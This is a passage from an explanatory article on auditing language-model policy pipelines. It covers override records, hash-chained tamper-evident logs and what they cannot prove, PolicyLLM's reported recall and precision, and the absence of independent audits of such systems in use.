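| Every override, with the old value, the new value, the person and the reason | Distinguish corrections from facts |

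The model's unedited output matters because running the same pipeline again may not reproduce it, especially after a vendor has updated the model.

Records of which fact and which rule led to a refusal can also help the people affected, who can then challenge whichever is wrong. Colorado's notices sometimes gave no reason beyond "Eligibility Denied", and one family received 71 conflicting notices about Medicaid in six months.

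### What a tamper-evident log proves

Some systems protect their records with a hash chain. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing the data almost certainly changes the code. Each log entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

`hashᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hashᵢ₋₁)`

If someone changes a refusal to an approval in a hash-chained log, the hash of that entry no longer matches, and neither do the hashes that depend on it. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the latest hash, because a person who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate all the affected hashes. The auditor also can't use the chain to detect a decision that the system never logged.

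An intact log proves that the entries are the ones the system wrote, but not that the decisions were right. If a rule mistakenly counts the refund deadline back from departure, the log still accurately records the passenger's request, the rule and the wrongful refusal.

*PolicyLLM* turns written policies into rules, checks a language model's answers against them and stores each decision in a hash-chained log. In its developers' tests, it had the best results of ten methods, but it missed 28% of what it should have found (recall 0.72), and 23% of what it reported was wrong (precision 0.77). The log would preserve those errors as securely as the correct results.

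Most of the evidence on language-model policy pipelines comes from their developers, including AWS's researchers, Habib and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues. *Integrating Formal Verification into LLM Pipelines for Regulatory Compliance and Analysis Workflows*, by Laxman, Mayer and Ramakrishnan, calls a planned system for US government contracts more auditable but reports no audit. None of these publications is an independent audit of a pipeline in use, though one may exist elsewhere. The Georgetown researchers were independent of the companies whose models they tested, but they examined prototypes, not a system used to decide benefits.
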